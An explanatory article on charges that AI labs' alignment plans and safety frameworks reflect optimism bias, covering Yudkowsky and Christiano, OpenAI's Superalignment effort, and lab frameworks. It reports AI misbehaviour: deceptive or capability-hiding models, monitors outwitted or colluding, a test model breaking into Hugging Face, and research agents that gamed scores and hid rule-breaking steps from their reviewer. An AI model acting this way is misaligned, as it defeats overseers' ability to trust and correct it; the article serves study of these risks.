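# Charges of optimism bias against AI labs' safety plans and timelines

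## Optimism bias and Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" of 2022

Optimism bias is the tendency to judge good outcomes more likely, or bad ones less likely, than the evidence warrants. Since 2022, critics have accused frontier labs of this bias. These are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The critics argue that the labs plan as though alignment will prove tractable and the work will finish in time. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its makers intend or what is right by human standards. Some critics add that commercial incentives sustain this optimism, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

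*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, is the standard demonstration of optimism bias. Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as divorce. He did not check these estimates against what later happened to the students.

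In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to a related error, in which people underestimate how long their own project will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5, and only 29.7% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. Their estimates for the worst case averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished by even those. The averages exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later. The best guesses did correlate with the actual times at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

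None of this shows that a particular plan is too hopeful. Most of a class cannot be safer than the class average unless the risks are heavily skewed, so some students must be wrong. But many are right, and the answers don't show which. The US National Cancer Institute, in *Optimistic bias*, describes Weinstein's result as a group-level bias. Even the group-level bias is disputed. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, imagine people who know their own future. If the 6% who will get lung cancer circle +3 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the other 94% circle −1, the average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76. A researcher would read that as optimism, though nobody has made a mistake. In five studies that controlled for such artifacts, they found no remaining optimism.

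The thesis study has stronger evidence because it compared predictions with actual dates. The labs' hardest task has no such date yet. The essay *Planning Fallacy* gives the usual remedy of asking how long similar projects took, but nobody has aligned a superintelligence (an AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work) before. A critic therefore has to argue from the nature of the problem.

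### The claim and its limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *AGI Ruin* on the web forum LessWrong on June 5, 2022. He had by his own count spent twenty-one years on the subject. *AGI Ruin* argues in 43 numbered points that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the general competence of a human mind, would kill everyone on anything like the present course. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, answered two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument, so the exchange often sets his judgment against Yudkowsky's.

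Yudkowsky sets a low bar in *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one world-changing engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts any survivors at all as a success. He also considers alignment possible, writing that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares the situation to early neural networks, most of which relied for decades on the fragile sigmoid function until researchers adopted max(x, 0), which was far simpler and worked much better. Similarly robust solutions to alignment may exist, but he thinks humanity is not on course to find them in time. His charge is close to one of planning fallacy, since he thinks the labs and everyone else are working to a deadline they have not taken seriously.

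### The first critical try

Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to having only one chance to get alignment right. He argues that at some level of capability, an unaligned system can kill everyone. It might, for instance, design nanotechnology and pay a stranger on the internet to mix the ingredients, or break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Alignment has to hold the first time anyone runs a system at that level, which he calls the first critical try, because nobody would survive to correct the error. Researchers in other sciences can retry as often as they need, and he grants that with unlimited retries people would work alignment out within a century.

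Yudkowsky also argues that time is limited, guessing that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A developer therefore gains little by stopping at a weak, safe system, since somebody else will build the strong one. He concludes that someone must carry out a "pivotal act", using the first aligned powerful AI to do something large enough to prevent anyone from building an unaligned one. His usual example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that train AI models.

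Christiano accepts that alignment must be right on the first critical try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejects that second claim. He argues that researchers can study alignment through ordinary research and development, because they already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability (reading a model's internal workings) that they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions that they cannot yet answer. He worries that nothing compels a company to do this work, since a developer can build valuable products without solving alignment and so can push ahead to AGI with the problem unsolved. He concludes that the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

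The accusation is only partly fair. Yudkowsky writes, in the same item that introduces the critical try, that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. He and Christiano actually disagree about how much of that information will still be true of stronger ones. But Christiano's way of dividing the problem matters for the charge against the labs. If the science can proceed by trial and error, then misplaced hope does harm through management decisions, such as how long to test and whether to continue after a bad result, and a patient company could avoid much of that harm.

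Christiano also thinks it is wrong to expect a single decisive moment. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people by more mundane means or have transformed research and development. He calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions: better alignment research, convincing demonstrations of the risk, and the use of resources that an unaligned system would otherwise have seized to grow. This weakens the case that one enormous feat is needed, but it does less to answer the argument about the first critical try, since even a gradual series of increasingly dangerous systems includes a first one that could not be called back.

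### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalizing it afterward. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and hope that the good behavior carries over to conditions where mistakes would be lethal. Yudkowsky considers this transfer the weak point of most proposals. He argues that some problems will not appear at low capability and that others will return after a first patch has suppressed them.

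Yudkowsky's main example is deception, in which a system changes its outward behavior to look more aligned than it is. Lacking better information, he makes the rough guess that deception is the median alignment problem in order of appearance. About half of all the problems would then first arise after systems have begun to deceive, when their behavior is no longer reliable evidence. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee every dangerous one, produce it, and find a remedy that still worked in the real case. It may be impossible to reproduce faithfully a system's discovery that it really could defeat its makers. He expects training against toy versions to produce local patches that would break inside a superintelligence.

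Christiano sees no such leap in the way companies build AI, because they can keep training a system as its capability rises, so no method has to handle a large jump in capability all at once. He also doubts that a dangerous system could hide its abilities for long. Training constantly rewards impressive results and so selects against hiding them, and a slightly less capable system will already have revealed the danger. If researchers fail to solve deception, he argues, everyone dies whatever the later problems are; if they solve it, they can study the later problems with honest evidence. The order in which the problems appear therefore makes no real difference to the overall odds. He adds that researchers can study deception ahead of time.

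Yudkowsky's "half" is a guess, and he presents it as one. Christiano's conditional also has a gap, because developers act on their belief about whether they have solved deception, and that belief may be wrong. A company that wrongly thought its model was honest would move on to the later problems feeling reassured, while relying on corrupted evidence. Optimism bias would do the most harm here, and neither man's argument rules it out. Gradual progress may also happen quickly. Christiano himself expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones, and he expects the transition from "large impact on the world" to an unrecognizable world to take years, with a real chance of months.

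In a later reply, *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*, the LessWrong writer Noosphere89 (2024) takes the attack on this part of the list further, arguing that developers can shape what a model learns and values by writing its training data themselves. They can also expose a model inclined to deceive or to seize power by setting traps that it could not tell from the real world. Such traps would answer Yudkowsky's warning that a system aware of its situation can choose to behave well while people are looking. However, they must be convincing, because a model that suspects a test can behave well just to pass it, and even perfect traps help only if developers set them.

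The most consequential disagreement is over how much AI itself can help with alignment. Christiano expects systems to contribute to alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous, by proposing ideas, finding faults in them and suggesting repairs. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. OpenAI's Jan Leike based his own case for optimism on a similar hope in December 2022. Yudkowsky objects that people could not check the work, because a plan good enough to save the world would draw on knowledge that its human readers lacked. Christiano replies that in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. That generalization is sound for cooperative colleagues, but the dispute is over whether it extends to a system that may be trying to mislead its reviewers, and in 2022 practical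 experience in other fields offered little evidence on that. Christiano concedes part of the point, asking why anyone should think that AIs will solve alignment if people fail to.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for LessWrong's retrospective on 2022, treats the two as representatives of two camps in the field. According to one remark in the discussion there, both camps can picture gradual improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence, but they disagree about how hard it is to stop in between, at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. A plan that relies on AI to do the alignment work depends on being able to stop there.

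### Bright-eyed newcomers

The passage of *AGI Ruin* that deals most directly with optimism describes a young scientist or entrepreneur who confidently takes on a hard problem and ignores the warnings of tired veterans. The work then goes wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and the newcomer becomes a veteran. Yudkowsky does not object to most fields working this way. His example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which began AI as a discipline. The organizers wrongly expected a selected group working "together for a summer" to make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement, but their mistake did little harm.

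Yudkowsky argues that the first big disappointment with AGI will kill the people who would have learned from it, so no one will gain that experience. The rational course, in his view, is to adopt now whatever view people can predict the experience would teach them. This is a harsher form of the remedy for the planning fallacy, which is to consult one's past record, because with AGI there is no such record. The students surveyed by Buehler and colleagues had one they could have used, since they said that about two thirds of their past projects had finished later than expected.

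Christiano replies that he does not think Yudkowsky's account of how research goes reflects knowledge of the history of science or experience inside a working academic discipline. He cites two of Yudkowsky's wrong forecasts. One was that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and the other was that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two wrong forecasts are weak evidence about anyone's judgment, and they don't refute the observation about newcomers. Christiano himself gives a reason to believe it. He notes that researchers in other fields pick problems that look just within reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody has ensured that it can be solved.

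Christiano's broader objection, that Yudkowsky is overconfident, is stronger. He says Yudkowsky's certainty rests largely on his own attempts at the problem, and that society has put very little total effort into it. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down. Christiano counts this as only weak evidence that the task is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is, that it may be very hard, and that people may well fail at it even if it is easy.

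He also argues that Yudkowsky assumes a future AI could find some clever way to cause trouble, without naming it, but judges research programs by their current versions, as though later researchers could not improve them. Hopes for avoiding disaster can also be alternatives to one another, so refuting one doesn't refute the rest. Yudkowsky admits that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". That is true, and it is a reason to doubt near-certainty of doom as well as reassurance. Outsiders' predictions can also be biased toward pessimism. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish a task, the observers overestimated the time.

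### "There's no plan"

Near the end of the list, Yudkowsky makes the accusation that later critics would direct at particular companies. He writes that a civilization that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier, and the people responsible for it would spend their effort looking for its flaws. He sees no candidate plan without gaping holes. In his view, most organizations have no plan at all, and a few know only that they ought to produce a "pretend plan" for appearances.

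"List of Lethalities" criticizes much more than the labs. Yudkowsky is especially harsh about the field of AI safety, whose researchers, he says, mostly choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish. He thinks a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise. Companies appear chiefly as competitors. He repeatedly names Facebook AI Research as the group that will destroy the world a few months after a more careful group has held back. He also says its leaders openly scorn talk of AGI safety, which is an accusation of indifference rather than optimism. The list doesn't examine any company's safety plan closely, so it isn't enough on its own to show that a particular lab has misjudged its odds.

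A later, abridged version hosted by MIRI and last updated in May 2025 is more pointed. In it, Yudkowsky says that "those who say their goal is AGI" look for technical faults less diligently than engineers double-check an ordinary bridge. He says they argue about who should control the bridge, and never about how strong its steel needs to be. The comparison at least suggests that an outsider could test a company by how much of its effort goes into trying to break its own plan.

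Christiano replies that the list does not engage with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. He grants that this may not be its purpose, but says the omission matters to anyone estimating the probability of disaster. His objection gives readers a reason not to rely entirely on Yudkowsky's claim that every plan fails on inspection, though it does not supply a plan that passes.

### What both men accept

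The two lists agree on many points, most of which count against optimistic plans. Christiano sees a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. He writes that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and he expects no strong consensus about the danger before it is already serious. He calls it wishful thinking to answer a story of disaster with "we wouldn't let that happen". In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, but the response to COVID lowered his estimate. He also agrees that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties because researchers drift toward whatever is tractable.

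Christiano also warns against a habit much like the one Yudkowsky complains about, in which some people decide they might as well assume there is hope and then plan for a world where alignment is unrealistically easy. Even if alignment does prove easy, he says, they will probably have guessed wrong about how. He thought no plan that existed in June 2022 had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification. He described the prevailing approach as finding out whether alignment became a real problem and improving things from there. He would have preferred to start with a plan that at least looked workable on paper.

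## OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment in four years

Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that nobody had a credible public plan for aligning powerful AI. OpenAI published a plan on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team that would try to "solve the core technical challenges" of aligning a superintelligence within four years. The team's leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to what it would buy later.

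OpenAI conceded in the announcement that it had no way to control a superintelligence, and that its main method, which relied on people supervising a model, would fail once models became much smarter than their supervisors. The team therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute to help align more capable systems. Before relying on it, the team would search its behavior and internal workings for problems, and would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether these checks caught them. OpenAI wrote that "we're not guaranteed to succeed" but that it was optimistic. It added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so.

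In Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. He said the team should know after two years which techniques would align the automated researcher, and should have mostly finished that researcher after three, if models were capable enough by then. He chose four years because the goal felt achievable and a solution would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. He did not mention how long similar research had taken, which is the usual check on the planning fallacy. But a team can reasonably aim for a date it may miss, so the charge of optimism bias has to rest on Leike's reasons for expecting the plan to work.

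### Leike's reasons for hope

Leike had explained those reasons in December 2022, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He thought AI had developed favorably. Researchers had once expected to reach AGI by training agents from scratch in games, which would have left the agents knowing little about human values. Language models learn a great deal about human preferences from text, and they had been surprisingly easy to improve. Using about 50,000 human comparisons, OpenAI had raised its InstructGPT model's ratings as much as making the model 100 times larger would have.

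He also thought the task was smaller than it looked, because people only had to align a system that could make more alignment progress than they could. In his view, that system could work without internet access, persistent memory or long-term goals, and OpenAI could trade some of its efficiency for safety because it would not compete for customers. He expected language models to become smart enough for the job and thought researchers could improve them step by step as long as they had some useful measure of progress.

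Much of this depends on Leike's claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If he is right, AI systems can do the research while people focus on checking it. He gives examples from mathematics, sports, smartphones and the management of employees. His closest comparison is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

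Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called that figure "pretty terrible". When two committees disagree, one of them is wrong, so 23% disagreement means that at least 11.5% of the decisions are wrong. Even committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²) at a conference that accepts one paper in four. The reviews are informative, as Leike says, but a lab that approved alignment methods this way would approve some bad ones.

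Leike did not claim that his examples settled the question for alignment research. He pointed out that a deceptive argument can be easier to make than to expose. For example, a malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

### A dangerous first step

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Reuters that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone put it to work on safety. "You have to solve alignment before you build human-level intelligence," he said. Leike replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a roughly human-level system "aligned enough to solve alignment" is much easier than solving the whole problem. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would keep the system at human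 level.

Leike replied in a long comment under Mowshowitz's post that language models had been moving fairly slowly through the range of human ability, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was at about the level of a well-read college undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research if people could align them well enough. He told Filan that the team could also test models for dangerous skills, such as lying consistently or copying themselves out of the company's computers. He said the team was not trying to make models better at research, because other people would do that anyway. Mowshowitz considered this last point a reason for pessimism, since an AI that can do alignment research can also help make AI more powerful.

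Under Leike's plan, the first alignment attempt that has to succeed would be on a system weaker than a superintelligence, which should make success easier. But no model reaches human level at everything at once. Leike himself noted that models were far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a model that is mediocre at research could already be excellent at lying.

### Flaws in a chain of AIs

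Mowshowitz compared the rest of the plan to a game of telephone. He expected flaws to carry over and grow as each AI aligned a smarter one, because the system doing the aligning is at a disadvantage at every stage. Leike replied that people would take ideas from each system without inheriting its values. If an aligned model invented a better training method, people could use it to train the next model or retrain the same one. He compared the process to the development of the first compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Programmers wrote a minimal one by hand and used it to build a better one.

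Using AI systems to develop an alignment method works as long as people can judge the method. But Leike told Filan that he wanted AI systems to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. With the equivalent of millions of researchers at work, he said, people could not look at everything and would miss important bugs. He proposed that AI systems help with the checking. A flawed model could then pass on its flaws by approving a bad method, even if people never copied its values.

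Christiano was warier than Leike of AI systems that judge one another's work by its results. A system trained to get good results may find that seizing control of the sensors or the reward is the surest way to get them. Judging a plan before anyone carries it out is safer, but it wastes anything the AI knows that its overseers don't. Christiano did not think either problem was large in 2023. He still found it very plausible that AI could do a great deal of research before becoming dangerous, which is most of what Leike's plan requires.

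### The charge of "optimism bias"

Christiano agreed with many of the claims in Leike's essay but objected to how Leike had selected the evidence. Christiano would have strongly expected some of the successes that Leike counted as reasons for optimism. Leike had not listed the matching reasons for pessimism, such as methods that had not yet worked well. Mowshowitz agreed, and wrote that the individual statements could be reasonable but "the optimism bias is clear if you zoom out".

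Leike did not address this charge in his comment, but he had partly answered it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Success should raise confidence only if failure seemed possible beforehand, and Leike wrote that he had considered it reasonably likely that training on human preferences wouldn't work. He also reported, as a bad sign, that when asked to critique their answers, OpenAI's models left out some flaws they could recognize. The gap was small but did not shrink as the models grew. He warned that people who succeed on "easy mode" may still fail on hard mode.

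Leike acknowledged the bad news, though he organized the essay around five reasons for hope and presented the doubts as caveats or as objections to rebut. This structure is natural in an essay meant to explain his optimism, but it makes the essay a poor guide to the odds of success.

### The cost of a false success

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that excess optimism does far more damage than excess caution. He wrote that he could deal with a lot of overly pessimistic organizations, but that overconfidence at companies like OpenAI was "one of the primary ways we die". He wanted OpenAI to admit that it would be extremely difficult to tell whether the team had succeeded.

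Leike came close to that admission when he spoke to Filan. If everyone agrees that a system is misaligned, he said, nobody will deploy it. He worried more about a system that is "probably fine" when a few experts object and each week of delay costs a billion dollars. He wanted better measurements and independent auditors, because people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe. Filan pointed out that delay could also reduce safety if the system would have helped with alignment research, and Leike agreed. Habryka could answer that people can recover from a delay.

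A team that overestimates its chance of solving alignment can trust an apparent success much more than it should, even if its tests are no worse. Suppose a team has a 15% chance of solving alignment, always recognizes a real success, and has a 10% chance of mistaking a failure for success. It will declare success with a probability of 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.10) = 0.235, and about 36% of those declarations will be false (0.085 / 0.235). If the team wrongly thinks its chance of solving alignment is 50%, it will expect only 9% of them to be false (0.05 / 0.55).

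The 10% is invented. The 15% is roughly what bettors on the prediction market Manifold gave the project soon after the announcement, although they were betting on the team's own verdict, which might be wrong. Mowshowitz bet against success and described this partly as a bet on the team's ability not to fool itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the worry to AI systems that do research and are not trying to sabotage anything. Where the work is hard to check, people and AI systems may miss the same errors and become wrongly confident that they have aligned the next model.

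### Deadlines and optimists

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the idea of solving alignment by a deadline. He wrote that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make them reliable through continuous refinement. Leike had already accepted part of this in his essay, writing that he no longer thought people had to find a once-and-for-all solution themselves, and that they should keep supervising AI systems after deployment. OpenAI nonetheless chose the word "solve" and set a deadline. Mowshowitz agreed with LeCun about the wording, but did not think it safe to wait for a dangerous system and refine it afterward.

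OpenAI did not commit to stopping any work if it missed its four-year goal. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a binding promise to abandon work on more capable AI in that case, and the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued for a pause in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* (2023). Mowshowitz would have welcomed a commitment, but worried that the company could then more easily fool itself into thinking the team had succeeded.

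Sherjil Ozair, an AI researcher, defended the optimism. He described Sutskever as someone who believes every problem is solvable and keeps trying until his team solves it. Ozair thought it was better to believe wrongly that four years is enough than to believe the task impossible and never try. "It takes irrationality to do hard things," he wrote. Mowshowitz replied that he had founded several businesses without needing false beliefs, knowing that each would probably fail. But he liked the ambitious date, since a project that takes six years might have taken seven without it.

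Ozair gives a good reason to attempt the project, but not to let its most hopeful members decide whether it has worked. Under OpenAI's own footnote, they would have had to convince outsiders that it had.

### The missing compute

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him OpenAI's leaders had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

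Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team got 1–2% of the company's compute.

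The pledge was ambiguous. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final installment. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, though the closure made a large final installment seem unlikely. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They emphasized testing the models then in development more than theories about future ones.

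These events show that Leike was too hopeful about his own company. They don't show how hard alignment is, because the team never had the resources its schedule assumed. It is less clear whether OpenAI's leaders ever meant to deliver the compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned. That would fit a sincere promise that lost its main defender. Another source said the team had lacked compute from the start, which is less consistent with a sincere promise.

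### Automated alignment research in 2026

By Leike's schedule, the automated alignment researcher should have been mostly done by July 2026. OpenAI still relies on the idea, and two August 2026 studies by Anthropic researchers and fellows give some indication of how well it works.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that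 made no progress on one benchmark got zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours developing each of their own ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average, and starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

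The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded the cheating they detected, but people who rely on such agents will also have to worry about undetected cheating.

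The agents did useful alignment research at about $4 an hour, which is strong evidence for part of Leike's bet. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks could already measure. They left out problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer, and a superintelligence would pose many such problems.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge which research is worth doing. It showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Other humans matched them an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both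 were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Leike claimed only that evaluating research is easier than producing it, but the human results show that evaluation can still be hard. Before discussing their disagreements, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by adding discussion, keeping only judgments made with strong confidence, and dropping pairs with similar scores. Proposals are probably harder to judge than finished papers, which were Leike's main example. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might help them, but a lab with thousands of automated researchers would have little time for each proposal either.

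The four years end in July 2027. Leike told Filan in 2023 that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public and then look for more time or a different approach. Since OpenAI has closed the team, the company's leaders would now have to do this.

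## Safety frameworks and the argument from incentives

OpenAI attached no penalty to missing its four-year goal, but a safety framework is supposed to be stricter. It is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the company would stop developing or deploying a model. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Critics have since read these documents as evidence of how optimistic the companies are.

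### How a framework works

A company first names dangerous capabilities that a model might develop. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The company then tests its models for signs of these capabilities and adds safeguards once a model has one. For the weapons threshold, the safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests, bounties for outsiders who find a way past them, and tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run it. Under a strict framework, a company that lacks the safeguards stops training or releasing the model until it has them.

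Other thresholds are much harder to test. Anthropic counts AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the second condition, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic was trying to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, and it admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

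### The review of five frameworks

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, April 2025) reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. MIRI published the review as its authors' own view. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, but they argue that people who are less worried should also find the frameworks inadequate.

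Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that the companies treated test results as the truth about a model. A test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test doesn't show that it is unable, because better prompting, new tools or further training may bring the ability out later, and a capable model might underperform on purpose. They added the missing words to the companies' sentences, so that DeepMind's safeguards apply to models "assessed as" reaching a threshold. The words matter because OpenAI had a procedure for overruling a false alarm but none for discovering that it had missed a real danger.

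Anthropic's own records support the charge of optimism bias. After its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be low. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of its AI research thresholds.

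The best evidence came from OpenAI. During testing in the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. One incident can't establish a general tendency, but Collman and colleagues had warned about this failure, in which OpenAI's low estimate of the model led it to omit the monitoring that might have corrected the estimate.

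Collman and colleagues also object that the companies guard only against dangers they have foreseen. Meta would consider a catastrophe only if it could identify a causal path to it and simulate the scenario. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the problem well enough, yet it also promised to make a compelling case that it was leaving out no substantial threat. The reviewers compare this to crossing a minefield, where a walker has to allow for mines that the detector misses. A company can't write a test for a danger nobody has thought of, so in practice the reviewers are asking for wider safety margins and earlier stops.

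None of the five companies gave a figure for residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied, or described how it would produce one. The reviewers contrast this with NASA, which publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would halt.

The reviewers praised Anthropic for recognizing that tests are imperfect, and DeepMind for including a section on models that only pretend to be aligned. DeepMind proposed to catch such models by automatically monitoring their written reasoning. The reviewers doubted this would work, because a model could outwit a weaker monitor, and a monitor that was a copy of the model might collude with it.

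### Google's longer plan

DeepMind set out its approach at greater length that month in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Mowshowitz reviewed it in *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025). He gave Google credit for writing down its plan and assumptions, but he was wary of one assumption, "approximate continuity", which holds that AI will not suddenly become much more capable without a comparable jump in computing power or research effort.

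If progress is continuous, Google can test each system, fix the problems it finds and apply the lessons to a slightly stronger one, much as Christiano expected in 2022. Continuity is a reasonable forecast but a less suitable foundation for a safety plan, which also needs to work in some unlikely cases. If continuity were 80% likely and the plan depended on it, the plan would have at least a 20% chance of resting on a false assumption.

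### Revisions and false precision

The companies reply that they always meant to revise these documents. Anthropic calls its policy a living document and has sometimes changed it for practical reasons. In 2024, for example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

AI labs also have a case against putting numbers on the risk, because a published figure such as 0.3% would imply knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that the science of testing was too immature to say exactly how much margin to leave below a threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes the structured safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power as something to work toward. OpenAI warns that such arguments are hard to make as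 rigorous for AI because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

Collman and colleagues answer that even a guess within a factor of ten is useful, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different decision from a 0.2% chance. A company could write that it sees a 5% chance of catastrophe by some route it has not anticipated. They are right that a company that goes ahead has already judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down a number. But they also believe that the labs are under pressure to understate the danger, and that pressure would affect the numbers too. A number is still useful because outsiders can compare it with other estimates and notice when it changes.

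### Which criticisms still apply

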